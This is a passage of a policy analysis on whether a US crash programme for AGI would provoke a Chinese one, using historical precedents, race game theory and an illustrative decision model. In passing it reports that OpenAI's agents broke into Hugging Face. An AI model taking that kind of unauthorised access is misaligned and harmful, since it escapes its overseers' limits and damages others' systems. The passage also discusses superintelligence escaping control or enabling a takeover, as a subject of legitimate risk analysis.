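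China's spending on the 863 programme was small compared with the roughly $30 billion Washington spent on SDI in its first ten years. Akarinohon's *Program 863*, an encyclopedia entry, gives about 11 billion yuan of state money over three five-year plans, or between $1.3 billion and $3.2 billion depending on which year's exchange rate one uses. The entry credits the programme with results including the Loongson processors, the Tianhe supercomputers and the Shenzhou spacecraft. The programme ran for thirty years before the government merged it into a larger one in 2016.

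Popular histories treat 863 as China's answer to SDI. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, says the scientists wanted to meet the challenge of a worldwide "new technology revolution and competition". There was also a domestic argument unrelated to missile defence. China Daily recounts that before the letter, a speaker at the Hebei symposium had urged the authorities to start planning or see the gap with other space powers widen. SDI probably gave people who already wanted more research money a better reason to ask for it, and they asked for the parts that suited China.

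### The Soviet Union's two answers to missile defence

The Soviet Union faced the same two American programmes. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped it copy the American bomb, which it tested in 1949, and it later built more warheads than the United States. Its response to SDI was less direct. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs that response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Party's Central Committee.

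The Soviet leadership first responded to SDI with diplomacy and propaganda. Then, in July 1985, it approved two very large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defence and one for space-based weapons. They were meant to give the country, by 1995, the technical means to build its own missile defence. Officials presented this as an effort on the scale of SDI, but Podvig found that few of the projects were new. Ministries had included lasers and anti-satellite weapons dating from the 1970s, along with nearly every rocket and satellite under development, probably to secure steadier funding. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, but it could not stop the defence industry from going ahead.

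This copy lasted about two years. Its showpiece was Skif-DM, a mock-up of an orbiting laser weapon, launched on 15 May 1987. By then Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted an arms control agreement more than a missile shield. It had cancelled most of the experiments on board and nearly cancelled the flight. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

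Meanwhile, in July 1987, the Soviet ministries had proposed two cheaper programmes. One would help missiles get through an American shield, using faster engines, decoys and rotating bodies that would spread a laser's heat, and the other would attack the shield's satellites. Most of the technology was already proven. Engineers never fitted the missile countermeasures, because these were contingency plans in case the arms talks failed. Having the plans was enough to let Soviet leaders stop insisting on limits to SDI.

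Late in 1985, Soviet industry was largely using SDI to get funding for things it already wanted to build, though to an outsider Moscow would have seemed to be copying the American programme. Chinese chipmakers and AI laboratories would have the same incentive if Washington announced a crash programme for AGI, so the first large Chinese announcements would be a poor guide to Beijing's intentions. The later Soviet change of course is a less reassuring precedent, because it depended on experts who could explain in detail how a missile shield would fail, and nobody can yet do the same for AGI.

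### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

The next American shock came from a company, Google, though the work was largely British. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese world champion Ke Jie in May 2017. An Asia Society article notes that the Chinese government issued an ambitious AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game against AlphaGo. The popular story that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment" rests mainly on this sequence.

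Two professors who advised the government on AI told The New York Times that the AlphaGo matches had spurred politicians to invest, according to CNAS (2017), the website of a Washington think tank. But Ke Jie's defeat cannot have produced the State Council's AI plan. The plan is dated 8 July 2017, six weeks after his last game, and officials do not write a document that assigns work to ministries and provinces across the country that quickly. Four government bodies had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and the premier had put AI into the government's annual work report in March 2017, before Ke Jie played.

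Lee's defeat fits the dates much better, because it left sixteen months for drafting. The White House's strategy for AI research, published in October 2016, also fits them much better, and the Chinese drafters wrote that the major developed countries now treated AI as a national strategy. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) says that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

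In *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council wrote of building a "first-mover advantage". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) describes the document as a top-level blueprint with broad goals up to 2030, by which time China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The planners covered the whole field, from theory to applications, and left the choice of projects to others. They did not found a laboratory to rival DeepMind or single out its methods.

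They did not announce a budget either. The plan's best-known figure, a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, is a target for the industry's size, and much of the public money came later from local governments such as Nanjing's. China has already passed that target by the industry ministry's latest count, though the count depends on which companies the ministry includes.

### ChatGPT and the measures of 2023

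OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Chinese companies reacted before the state did. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and dozens of other firms announced large models that year. Wang Zhigang, then the science minister, admitted that China had a lot of work to do. He compared the task to football, where everyone can dribble and shoot but it is hard to play like Messi.

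The Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能 at the end of April, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the city of Beijing's programme followed in May. The main national document was a regulation. In July, seven government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. Companies that offer such services to the public must keep the output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment.

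The regulators' April draft was much stricter and would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. In July they asked only for effective measures to improve the data, and they exempted research and internal use that never reaches the public. Baidu and several others opened their chatbots to everyone at the end of August. So Beijing responded to the best-known American AI product mostly by letting companies make similar ones under rules it had loosened for their benefit, and it announced no state project to build a competitor.

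Even the regulation was only partly a response to ChatGPT. The internet regulator's rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images and video) were dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Chinese officials were also dealing with the restrictions Washington had imposed on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The chip shortage was as good a reason as ChatGPT for the city of Beijing to pool its computing power in spring 2023, and nobody outside the government can say how much each contributed.

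### Stargate and the money of 2025

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The venture would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Private investors were to provide the money, while the government offered mainly political support and help with obstacles such as electricity supply.

Large Chinese figures appeared at around the same time, and it was easy to pair them with the American one. Three of them deserve a closer look:

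- **The national AI fund.** State investors put about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion) into a fund for the AI industry. They registered it on 17 January, four days before Stargate, so it cannot have been a reply.
- **Bank credit.** The state-owned Bank of China announced its trillion-yuan programme on 23 January. No bank designs a five-year programme in two days, though it could have hurried the announcement. The sum also includes loans that customers must repay, so it is not comparable with a construction budget.
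- **The venture capital fund.** In March the planning ministry announced a state fund that would run for 20 years and draw in nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors. It covers quantum technology and hydrogen storage as well as AI. Such a long and broad scheme suits Beijing's general wish for patient investors and has little to do with a race to build data centres.

Xi Jinping gave a clearer indication of the leadership's thinking in April 2025, when he spoke to the Politburo about AI. He wanted to use the new whole-nation system to target advanced chips and basic software, and he called for self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications. Stargate may have added urgency, but American chip controls had already forced these priorities on Beijing. The detailed AI+ opinions, issued four months later, continued a policy that the leadership had announced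 before Stargate existed.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump started the Genesis Mission with an executive order on 24 November 2025, and his administration compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy wants to connect its supercomputers, national laboratories and scientific data so that AI can read the literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and operate the equipment. It hopes to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

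In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The White House puts the federal commitment above $5 billion, and partners have promised over $800 million more. Japan, the first foreign partner, is to contribute $500 million, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*.

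Chinese officials do not seem to have made any prominent public reply, but commentators paid more attention. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu that includes the project figures above, puts the Manhattan comparison in its headline and asks whether the United States can build the world's fastest machine for scientific discovery. It says the aim is not a larger chatbot. It also reports scientists' worry that the department's habit of dropping projects early, as a venture investor would, might hurt long-term basic research. It does not urge China to copy the project.

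Some foreign journalists thought China had already responded to Trump's order. On 23 December 2025, 29 days after the order, China's national supercomputing network, SCNet, launched a platform on which AI carries out research tasks. A scientist describes a task in ordinary language, and the system splits it into steps, assigns computing power, runs simulations and writes a report. The developers said a day's work could now take about an hour. Mondo's *Kinezi pustili u rad AI megamrežu i pretekli Ameriku*, a Montenegrin article relaying the South China Morning Post, presents the platform in its headline as a direct answer to Trump's "Manhattan Project".

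China is very unlikely to have built its national AI network, SCNet, in response to Trump's Genesis order of November 2025. *Китай бросил вызов Трампу, запустив национальную сеть ИИ*, from the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, reports that SCNet dates from 2023 and links more than 30 supercomputing centres. At launch, the platform was open to over 1,000 institutions and supported around 100 kinds of scientific work, which engineers could not have built in a month. China's science ministry had also begun promoting AI for research in 2023, and the State Council put science first among the six fields of AI+ in August 2025, three months before Genesis. The two governments were pursuing the same idea at the same time. At most, Trump's order may have influenced when China announced its platform and how prominently.

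Genesis is also a weak test of how Beijing would respond to a race for AGI. It spreads its money over hundreds of projects, so Chinese planners would have been right to see no threat in it.

### Comment on the measures of autumn 2026

Chinese reaction to the American "Super Intelligence" order of September 2026 has so far included more criticism than alarm. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an essay by the scholar Jiang Yuhao in a Chinese policy journal. Jiang thinks a new name does not address the reasons AI has disappointed economically. He argues that American productivity gains have stayed with data centre operators and software firms, and that today's models cannot learn the unwritten skills that factory work depends on. He also blames a few large companies for steering research towards replacing workers.

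Jiang proposes open models, public computing and tools that shop-floor workers can adapt, and cites AI+ as an example. He is a Chinese intellectual who sees the most ambitious language Washington has yet used about AI as a reason to keep spreading AI through the economy. But the article mentions no official post for him, and he was criticising a new label, which is much easier to dismiss than a programme with money and chips.

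### Why "after" does not mean "because of"

The fastest supposed replies are the least convincing, because work on each must have begun before the American event. The 2017 plan came six weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, the Bank of China's credit two days after Stargate, and the SCNet platform a month after Genesis. The 863 Programme came more than three years after Reagan's SDI speech, but it is a better candidate for a real reaction because there is a letter with named authors and a note in Deng's handwriting, though SDI was still one of several pressures.

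Chinese ministries also publish so much that almost any American announcement will be closely followed by a Chinese one, often by coincidence. Between 9 and 23 October 2026, Beijing issued five documents dealing with AI in the economy. An American event can still bring forward a Chinese plan that it did not cause, or enlarge the plan's budget, but such influence rarely leaves a public trace.

The list is biased because people remember the cases in which China did something next. It omits the Apollo programme, a real American crash programme, because China did not try to follow it to the Moon in the 1960s. Adding such cases would make copying look even rarer. But the one programme China did copy was the Manhattan Project, the model for the AGI proposal, and China made terrible sacrifices to copy it while very poor.

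This record can't support a percentage estimate, because three very different leaders made the decisions, and all four cases under Xi concerned company products, private investment or a scattered research programme. The record is good evidence that Beijing does not copy the US automatically, but much weaker evidence of what Xi would do if he came to see an American programme the way Mao saw the bomb.

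| American move | How it reached the leadership | Time to a decision | Money | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Nuclear threats and the crisis over Taiwan's islands | Decision in January 1955, about five years after the Party took power | Reportedly over half of defence research spending, 1965–79 | Copied the weapon but not the size of the arsenal |
| SDI, 1983 | Four scientists' letter to Deng | Three years to the letter, then eight months to a programme | About 11 billion yuan over three five-year plans | Selected seven fields and left out missile defence |
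| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | Advisers, with planning already under way | Up to 16 months | No budget in the plan | Selected AI as a whole, with no rival to DeepMind |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The product's fame and Chinese companies' own efforts | Five months to the Politburo, under eight to the regulation | No national sum announced | Regulated and encouraged companies that were making similar products |
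| Stargate, January 2025 | Public announcement | No decision clearly traceable to it | 60 billion yuan fund (earlier); 1 trillion yuan in bank support | Continued existing plans |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Public announcement | SCNet platform after 29 days, on a network from 2023 | No figure reported for the platform | Parallel work, probably not a reply |

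## How a US programme could change Beijing's decision

Mao Zedong decided to build a nuclear bomb once he believed that China was in danger without one. Xi Jinping has given no public sign of thinking the same about AGI, but many opponents of a US crash programme argue that it would persuade him, and so create the rival that Washington had used to justify the programme.

This provocation argument requires Beijing to notice the programme, conclude that AGI is near, conclude that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage, and decide to mobilise. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen only about 41% of the time, so the argument can look persuasive at every step and still be more likely to fail than not.

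The argument is a case of the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to make itself safer, its rival cannot tell whether those steps are defensive and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. In their view, AI makes the dilemma worse because analysts cannot count it as they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could study the same models and disagree about who was ahead.

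### Noticing the programme

Chinese observers were paying attention before Congress had voted any money for a US programme. Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024) appeared about six weeks after the Commission's recommendation. Some proponents also say openly that dominance is a goal. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, calls for protecting AGI technologies while "maintaining U.S. dominance in this domain".

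A secret programme would probably not stay secret for long. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and that even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Secrecy might also make Beijing's reaction worse. Washington could not announce the limits of a programme it denied having, and Chinese intelligence officers who found a hidden data centre would have to guess what it was for.

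The most likely step is that Chinese officials would learn of a US programme. They would have more trouble judging whether it was a real crash programme, because Washington has been renaming ordinary offices "Super Intelligence".

### Concluding that AGI is near

The most direct evidence for the second link comes from informal conversations. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China and asked people there what might lead the country to take AGI seriously. One suggestion was that a high-profile, state-led American project would do it fastest, especially if its explicit goal was US dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily defeat their own purpose. The suggestion is plausible, but most of the people he asked said they did not know.

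The journalist Garrison Lovely is often cited for the same point, but his article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, draws on documents rather than interviews in China. He searched the Commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending an American race. The article's account of conversations in China comes from a comment that Lovely added at the end, in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarises a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu. Hsu had met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. According to Gwern, nobody there was interested in an AI arms race, because they trusted China to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough and then make more money from it. Gwern also reports that nobody would spend a billion dollars on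 a single training run without enthusiastic backing from the very top.

But Hsu also says, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, that American pressure "only causes a coalescence of effort here in China". He was talking about Washington's attempt to deny chips to Chinese companies. A company that can no longer buy a part has to find another source, whatever it believes about the future. An American AGI programme would take nothing away from Chinese companies when announced, so it could influence China only by changing beliefs there.

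Conversations of this kind show what well-informed people in China expect of their leaders, and only indirectly what the leaders think. They also describe a country that was not yet convinced AGI was close. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent, and saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Some people in the industry still doubt the whole pursuit of AGI. Qian's *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* translates an article arguing that humanity is running the wrong race, published by the research institute of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies.

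Such doubts leave plenty of room for a US programme to change minds in Beijing, but it should do so only to the extent that Washington would have needed good reason to launch it. Lovely's findings make a programme weaker evidence, since the Commission recommended a huge one without showing that China was racing or that AGI was close. He compares this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians justified a military build-up by claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although it had four and the United States had dozens. A Soviet official who took the build-up as proof of what American intelligence knew would have been badly misled. Officials in Beijing can read the Commission's report, and may decide that a US programme reflects Washington's own motives rather than evidence that AGI is close.

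### Concluding that the first to have it wins

Someone can believe that AGI is near and still think it does not matter much who builds it first. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage, one that would leave other states at the winner's mercy. The AI would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a country with surviving missiles could still threaten to retaliate. They built their argument on superintelligence because the case for AGI is less clear. A country might gain most from AGI by spreading it through its economy, which is what Jeffrey Ding would expect and roughly what Beijing is already trying to do with weaker systems.

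Some proponents describe AGI in a way that weakens this link. SCSP calls it the next general-purpose technology after electrification and digitisation. Ding uses the same comparison, so a Chinese planner could accept SCSP's description and still continue the AI+ initiative.

Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that defending against a determined state would require the top levels. If China could steal the finished model, coming second would be cheaper than racing to be first, and not much worse.

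But an American programme might affect this link more than the previous one, because the value of a lead depends partly on how its owner plans to use it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman observe that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. If the US government adopted and funded the same goal, Chinese leaders could feel threatened even if they did not expect an intelligence explosion.

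The stated purpose and form of a programme might therefore matter nearly as much as its size. A writer in Lawfare prefers the Apollo programme as a model because it involved the whole of society, whereas the Manhattan Project was too narrow. Beijing did not copy Apollo, and a broad programme with science and prosperity among its aims would probably alarm it less. But the same writer also wants to serve the Trump administration's goal of "global AI dominance", and a Chinese reader might remember that phrase better than the comparison with Apollo. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) had pointed out before the Commission reported that describing AI as a contest with China wins government support at home but also gives China a reason to compete.

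### Deciding to mobilise

If Beijing came to believe all this, whether it raced would depend on what it expected Washington to do. Game theory has two simple models of this choice. In each, two countries decide separately whether to race or hold back, and each country gets a score for each outcome.

The usual case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each country whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This game gives its name to a RAND report that Lisa Abraham and two colleagues published in 2025, *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the racers' view in the same form and then revise the scores, while Katzke and Futerman propose a different game, a trust dilemma:

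| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters much. In the first column, a country does better by racing whether the other holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). In the last column, it does better by racing only if the other races. Katzke and Futerman justify the last column by arguing that the reasons for wanting superintelligence are also reasons to fear it. Anything strong enough to defeat a great power could provoke a war before it was finished, destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and give whoever ran it the means to take over their own country. A state that understood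 this would prefer that nobody built it.

The scores in the trust dilemma also determine how confident a country must be in the other side's restraint to hold back itself. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one in nine. With these scores, Beijing could distrust Washington a good deal and still hold back. A US crash programme would push *p* close to zero, making racing the better choice.

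The provocation argument therefore depends on something like the trust dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, Chinese leaders who believed in AGI would race whether or not Washington did, so an American programme could provoke them only by making them believe in AGI. In a trust dilemma, it could also provoke them by ending their hope that both sides would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make both points, arguing that racing convinces the opponent that it must race too and may also persuade it, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible.

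Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised scores still favour racing unless a country is certain that the other side will hold back. Their paper lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But 3 is also the score for mutual restraint, so racing does just as well as holding back if the other side holds back, and better if it races. Holding back can be the better choice only if mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone, as Katzke and Futerman assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue later that cooperation has further benefits, and adding those to the scores would break the tie.

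Fear of an uncontrollable AI might not restrain Beijing either. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build one if America does not. If both outcomes are equally bad, a government that cares only about national survival would build it. The same reasoning applies to Beijing, and if America began a crash programme, Beijing would see a risk well above 20% that America would build superintelligence.

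### A decision model with invented numbers

Both games let Beijing only race or hold back, which leaves out most of what it could do. A slightly larger model can compare three of its options: carrying on as now, responding asymmetrically and copying the programme. All the model's numbers are invented, so it can show how the considerations interact but not what China will do.

Let *a* be the probability China's leaders assign to AGI being both near and decisive for whoever gets it first. Suppose China would lose 100 units if that were true and only the United States had AGI. Copying the programme would avert 30 units of that loss and cost 8, while an asymmetric response would avert 15 and cost 2. Carrying on would avert nothing and cost nothing extra. Each response is worth the loss it is expected to avert minus its cost, so copying is worth 30*a* − 8 and the asymmetric response 15*a* − 2.

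The asymmetric response is better than doing nothing when *a* is above about 0.13, because 15*a* is then greater than 2. Copying is better still when *a* is above 0.40, because the extra 15*a* it averts is then greater than its extra cost of 6.

Suppose the US programme also lengthens the American lead, so that a Chinese copy would arrive later and avert only 20% of the loss. Copying is then worth 20*a* − 8. It beats the asymmetric response only if 5*a* is greater than 6, which means *a* would have to be above 1.2. Since *a* is a probability, it can't be above 1, so copying is never the best response.

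| Beijing's *a* | Carry on | Asymmetric response | Copy (averts 30%) | Copy after the US lead grows (averts 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **0** | −0.5 | −5 | −6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | **1.75** | −0.5 | −3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 5.5 | **7** | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 10 | **16** | 8 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 13 | **22** | 12 |

*(Bold marks the best answer when copying averts 30% of the loss. In the last column's case, the asymmetric response is best from 0.25 upwards.)*

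A crash programme would therefore raise Beijing's belief in AGI, which moves it down the table towards copying, but it would also widen the US lead, which makes copying less useful. The second effect doesn't need to be large to outweigh the first, because even if Beijing were certain of AGI, copying would be best only if it averted more than 21% of the loss. Todd seems to have had a similar effect in mind when he wrote that a government that went ahead with a Manhattan Project would need much stricter export restrictions, which would make it harder for China to catch up.

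Suppose *a* is 0.20 before a US announcement, and Washington would be three times as likely to launch a crash programme if AGI really was near and decisive as it would be otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the announcement would raise *a* to 0.43, just far enough for Beijing to copy the programme. If Washington would be only one and a half times as likely, because it also starts programmes to please voters and companies, *a* would rise to 0.27 and Beijing would stop at an asymmetric response. The second link therefore depends heavily on the quality of the American evidence.

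The result that copying is never best assumes that China must choose one response, but it could both copy the programme and respond asymmetrically. If the benefits added up, adding a copy to an asymmetric response would be worthwhile above *a* = 0.27 in the first case and above 0.40 in the second. A longer American lead would then make copying less likely but would not rule it out. In practice the benefits would overlap, so the truth lies somewhere between the two versions.

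The model also omits Beijing's option of giving more to several competing laboratories without a central programme. If that cost 3 and averted 20%, it would beat the asymmetric response above 0.20, and copying would become best only above 0.50. This middle option would therefore be best across much of the range where a crash programme might otherwise look attractive. It is also the easiest option for an unsure government, which can add money gradually and stop.

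### Capabilities that anyone can see

Chinese leaders might be more alarmed by an astonishing demonstration of AI than by US government spending on it. Gwern imagines that the United States wins the race and shows its AGI to the world, and that Xi, realising his mistake, declares a national emergency and starts a programme to catch up within a year. In this scenario, the United States would have about a year of supremacy and no clear idea what to do with it. A private laboratory could make the same demonstration, so this would not require a government programme.

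The record supports part of this objection. The Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 within five months of ChatGPT's release, and *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* describes a conference in Beijing with sessions on recursive self-improvement. An American crash programme could not have alarmed the experts, because there was none. But the *Qiushi* article was about the fear of losing control, which is different from wanting to race.

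A demonstration shows what AI can do, but not what its owner intends. A crash programme for dominance would show what the United States intends and that it is willing to spend money to achieve it. The programme could also hide what American AI can do. Companies publish results to attract customers, but a military programme would classify them. Chinese analysts would then lose the evidence they now use to judge how far ahead the Americans are, and might assume the worst.

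If ordinary progress had already convinced Beijing, a US programme would reveal less to it. With *a* already at 0.80, the programme's main effect would be on the length of the American lead, and the model would support the proponents' view more than it does today. Whether a programme did more to convince Beijing or to change the American lead could therefore depend on when it began.

### The signals of 2026

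Washington may already have sent the signal. The Genesis Mission came with talk of a new Manhattan Project, although Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race* reported that the government had not yet said how it would fund it. By July 2026 the two governments were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In September Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and ordered his departments to call the technology Super Intelligence. If words like these could provoke China into a crash programme, it should be mobilising by now.

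At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi instead presented China as a country that shares AI and helps others build their own. Sheehan, in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reads this as an implicit contrast with the United States and notes that China has presented itself this way for more than three years. The speech came before the American steps of the autumn. Since then, Beijing has published more plans for spreading AI through the economy and proposed controls on exporting its best models.

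Ten or twelve weeks is too short a time to rule out a delayed reaction, since the 863 Programme came more than three years after Reagan's speech. But Rendall and colleagues mention that Washington has also decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought it was in a race for supremacy would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to compete, so Beijing has had good reason to discount Washington's talk of a race. A US programme with its own chips, money and chain of command would be harder to dismiss because it would be expensive to fake.

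The rhetoric may still have an effect later. Chinese officials who have heard many exaggerated claims may be slow to believe a true one, or they may look back at the speeches and conclude that the US was always seeking dominance.

### If Beijing would mobilise anyway

The argument that a US crash programme would provoke a Chinese one assumes that China would hold back if left alone. Some Americans think China is already doing what a crash programme requires. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project's real lessons were the importance of talent and steady research funding, and that China has learned them. If so, China would act the same way with or without an American programme, and US restraint would only give up a lead.

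However, talent and steady funding are useful to almost any science policy. The Manhattan Project stood out for its single goal and its urgency, and China's support for AGI research has neither. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is better evidence for the objection, and it embarrassed some of those who had described China as uninterested in AGI. In a discussion of *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, Lovely accepts that part of Gwern's comment has not held up well. He still sees a huge gap between a company trying to build AGI with some official support and a state paying for the project and controlling it. Not all the people in Chinese laboratories see themselves as rivals in a historic contest, either. In *Mandate of AI*, a writer who visited almost every major laboratory during nine days in spring 2026 describes researchers focused on the technology itself, without Silicon Valley's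 sense of deciding humanity's future.

But two of the reasons to think that no AGI race has begun have weakened, even without a US crash programme. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three such reasons: governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and many of the best models had open weights. Beijing has since required leading researchers to get approval for foreign travel, and drafted a licensing system for exporting large models. Neither measure amounts to mobilisation, and both have other explanations.

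The importance of the provocation argument depends on how much a US programme would raise the chance of a Chinese race. If the chance was 10% without a programme and 50% with one, the programme would be responsible for most of the danger. If it was 70% without and 80% with, the argument would be correct but unimportant. The evidence on China's present policy suggests that the chance without a programme is low. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race whatever happens, which is the hardest case. They think no country is ever in that position, because deterrence and agreements can change what an opponent does.

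### The case for a long lead

Proponents of a US programme can accept that Beijing would be alarmed and argue that a large enough lead would make its alarm harmless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay helped to popularise the idea of a race, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the leader could use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. One part of this argument fits the decision model, in which a longer lead can make copying a poor choice for China.

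In the model, a US lead discourages China from copying the programme, but China then turns to an asymmetric response, such as threatening sabotage, instead of accepting the lead. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which Washington could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. It might not know how far the Americans had got, which is unlikely because the programme would be hard to keep secret. Or it might be patient because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning, but that would require a close race, and the US would have no comfortable lead to use for safety work. A lead that discourages China from copying would therefore also remove one of its reasons for restraint.

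A lead also takes time to build. In the first year of a crash programme, Beijing would know the American goal but would not yet be too far behind to compete, so copying would look most attractive then. Washington could try to shorten this period by tightening chip controls first, although Beijing would see from the controls that something was coming. If Chinese spies could steal the American AI system, Beijing would be close behind at little cost, and the 20% in the model might become 30% again.

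*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* adds that the United States could end a race with more power relative to China than it has now, and still be in more danger than if neither country had raced. Aschenbrenner would answer that losing to an authoritarian state is worse than either outcome. But that is a reason to race only if China is racing or soon would be, and a US crash programme would itself make China more likely to race.

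## What a Chinese crash programme would require

A Chinese crash programme would have to bring many competing companies into a single project. China's leaders did something similar to build the atomic bomb, and the Party has since developed a standing method for it, the "new whole-nation system". But this system is better suited to goals that are easier to define than AGI, and even a well-run programme would need many chips that others are already using.

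### Who sets the goal and who does the work

Li Yin and Yu Wenhe (2023) of Fudan University write in *新型举国体制建设中如何借鉴发达国家经验* that the Central Committee was using the phrase "new national system" by 2015. Johnson, in *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, dates its formal introduction to about 2019. By then the Party feared losing access to foreign chips and other technology, and wanted a way to develop them at home.

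Xi and the Central Committee choose the goals and announce them in Party congress reports and five-year plans. Ministries, mainly the science ministry and the NDRC, organise the work. They rely on what the Party calls "national strategic scientific and technological forces", which include state-owned companies, leading universities, national laboratories, military research institutes and a few favoured companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Most other private firms count as "social resources", along with local governments, state banks and venture funds.

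Crash programmes were simpler under Mao. Jiang Xiaosheng (2025) describes how China built its bombs and first nuclear submarine with five scientific "armies", drawn from the industrial ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the universities, the defence institutes and local bodies. They all answered to the state and had no customers to lose. A company that joins a project today expects to sell the result, and officials judge the project partly by whether anyone uses it. The official formula, which Zhang Fen and Bai Qiang (2025) quote from a Party reform commission, is an organic combination of government, market and society.

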